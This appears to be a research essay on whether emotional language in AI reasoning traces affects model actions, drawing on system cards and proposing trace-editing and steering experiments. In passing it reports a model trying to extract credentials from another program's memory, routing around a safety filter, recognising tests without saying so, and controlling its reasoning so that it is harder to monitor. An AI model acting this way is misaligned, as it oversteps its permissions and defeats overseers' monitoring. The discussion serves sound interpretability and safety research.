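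The same card includes an analysis of about 20,000 conversations with Mythos 5.1 on each of two products. In Claude Code, a programming tool, about 0.7% of sessions had a negative emotional tone, and all of those involved task failure. In the Claude chat app, 1.5% of conversations had a negative tone. Of those, 90.3% involved task failure, and most of the rest involved abusive users. If a model usually sounds unhappy because it has already failed, failures will be common in transcripts with a negative tone whether or not unhappiness causes failure.

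Anthropic published a newer card, for Claude Mythos 5.2, in November 2026. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) found few surprises in the card's welfare assessment.

Comparing runs on the same task would reduce this problem but not remove it. A model may make a mistake early in one run, then express more frustration and take a worse final action than it does in another run.

A correlation can even suggest the opposite of the real effect. In one session, Mythos Preview couldn't sign a piece of code because it had no credentials. After the user objected, "But you did it before!", the model eventually tried to extract credentials from another program's memory. An internal feature for unsafe and risky code was active during this session, but when Anthropic strongly amplified it, the model searched for credentials much less. Amplifying similar features often made the model refuse outright.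 A sentence like "I have a bad feeling about this" might likewise appear before many reckless actions and still make them less likely.

### What a trace can leave out

Traces don't always contain the reasons for an action, so researchers can't rely on reading them alone. In the triangle example, the model wrote about a demon and never mentioned its memorised answer.

In a calmer example from the Mythos Preview card, a safety filter stopped the model from writing a dangerous setting into a script. The model wrote that the filter was right, then planned to leave a space where the user could add the setting later. Internal features related to evasion and secrecy were active, but the model mentioned neither in its text. Other readings suggested that the model represented the workaround as legitimate, so it wasn't necessarily hiding a guilty motive. The filter caught the second attempt too, and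 the model then wrote a clean script.

Anthropic compared Opus 4.6's text with its internal state more systematically, though not for emotion. During a blackmail test, the researchers steered the model away from recognising that it was being tested, which almost eliminated its written remarks about being in a test. They used an activation oracle, a model that describes another model's activations in words, to look for unwritten recognition. The oracle's descriptions still showed signs of recognition in a fairly high proportion of transcripts.

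That proportion may be too high, because the researchers checked 50 tokens per transcript and counted the whole transcript if any one of them suggested recognition. If the oracle wrongly reported recognition on 2% of tokens, and its mistakes were independent, it would wrongly flag

$$1 - 0.98^{50} \approx 64\%$$

of transcripts. A similar search for hidden desperation would need a set of transcripts where there is no reason to expect any.

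More recent models may also have more control over their traces. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 was among the best models it had tested at controlling the contents of its reasoning, and treats this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. A calm trace from such a model is therefore less reassuring than one from Gemma.

Emotional text can be useful even if it doesn't affect the model's actions. Anthropic has sometimes used signs of negative emotion to find badly designed training tasks, so training emotion out of reasoning traces could remove a warning sign.

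### Editing the trace and sampling again

To find out whether an emotional sentence affects an action, researchers can change the sentence and let the model continue. Suppose that a trace consists of some earlier text $p$, an emotional sentence $e$ and some later text $s$, and that $a$ is a bad action. If $e'$ is a neutral version of the sentence, researchers can measure two effects:

$$\Delta_{\text{edit}} = P(a \mid p, e, s) - P(a \mid p, e', s),$$

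$$\Delta_{\text{resample}} = P(a \mid p, e) - P(a \mid p, e').$$

One way to test how a sentence in the reasoning trace affects the action is to edit the sentence, keep the rest of the trace, and sample only the action. Another is to edit the sentence, delete everything after it, and have the model write the rest again. Suppose the model cheats in 60% of runs with the original sentence. If the rate falls to 57% in the first test and 40% in the second, the sentence affects cheating mainly by changing what the model writes next.

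Paraphrasing an emotional sentence in a reasoning trace is more informative than deleting it. "This is hopeless, nothing works" expresses despair, but it also records that every attempt has failed. Without that information, a model might act differently for purely practical reasons. The paraphrase "None of the attempts has worked" keeps the information and removes most of the emotion. Researchers should also paraphrase an unemotional sentence in the same trace as a control, because any edit could affect the model's behavior.

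After researchers resample a despairing sentence, the model may immediately write another, so they have to keep replacing such sentences until it acts, as with Shah's rewritten replies. Researchers should also use many different traces. They would learn much more about the model from 20 samples of each of 100 traces than from 2,000 samples of one trace, which give a precise answer only about that trace.

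The reverse test inserts an emotional sentence into a calm trace. The control should be a neutral sentence that gives the same information, inserted in the same place. If "I'm never going to get this right" makes the model cheat more than "The last three fixes failed", the emotional wording probably affects the model's behavior.

Finding that wording affects actions wouldn't settle the debate between the two accounts, because a model that only imitates human writing could also follow a desperate sentence with a desperate action. To test for an internal state, researchers can keep the trace the same and steer the model while it processes the trace and chooses an action. If steering changes the choices in a way that fits the emotion, and steering in random directions doesn't, something other than the words is affecting them. If replacing the emotional text with neutral paraphrases also leaves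 the choices unchanged, the text probably reflects the state but has little effect of its own.

### Experiments that come close

Soligo and colleagues used part of the editing method when they had several models continue Gemma's paraphrased replies. On questions without numbers, the base models wrote highly frustrated text in only 5% to 14% of continuations, even though each opening ended at the first emotional phrase. So an emotional opening doesn't necessarily lead to escalating frustration. But the researchers deliberately kept the emotion in the paraphrases, and they measured later emotion rather than actions.

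Anthropic measured the model's actions in the Mythos Preview experiment that Peiris discusses. The researchers cut real coding transcripts just before a destructive action and had the model continue while they steered it. Steering with directions such as "peaceful" made destructive actions more common, while directions such as "frustration" made them less common.

Negative emotions reduced destructive actions, probably because they made the model more likely to stop and think, and thinking generally made such actions less common. Anthropic compares this with rumination in people, who may hesitate more when they feel bad. If this explanation is right, a frustrated passage in a reasoning trace could accompany greater caution.

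The researchers tested a large panel of directions and reported the groups with reliable effects, so there may be some selection in the results. Readings from unsteered transcripts showed the same pattern, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

This experiment fixed the text before the cut but let the reasoning after it vary, so the steering might have changed the model's choice directly or only by making it think for longer. Researchers could separate these explanations by giving the model the same block of reasoning under every steering condition and sampling only the action. If frustration steering still reduced destructive actions, longer thinking couldn't be the only cause.

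Berg and Kaiser's experiment with two meaningless zones came closest to this, because the text was identical in every condition. But the text was about imaginary places and the choice was harmless, so the result may not carry over to an agent deciding whether to delete a project.

None of these three experiments replaces the emotional sentences in a trace with neutral ones and then measures what the model does next. The transcripts that Anthropic cut off just before a destructive action would be a good place to try this, since the researchers already have the text and a measure of the action.
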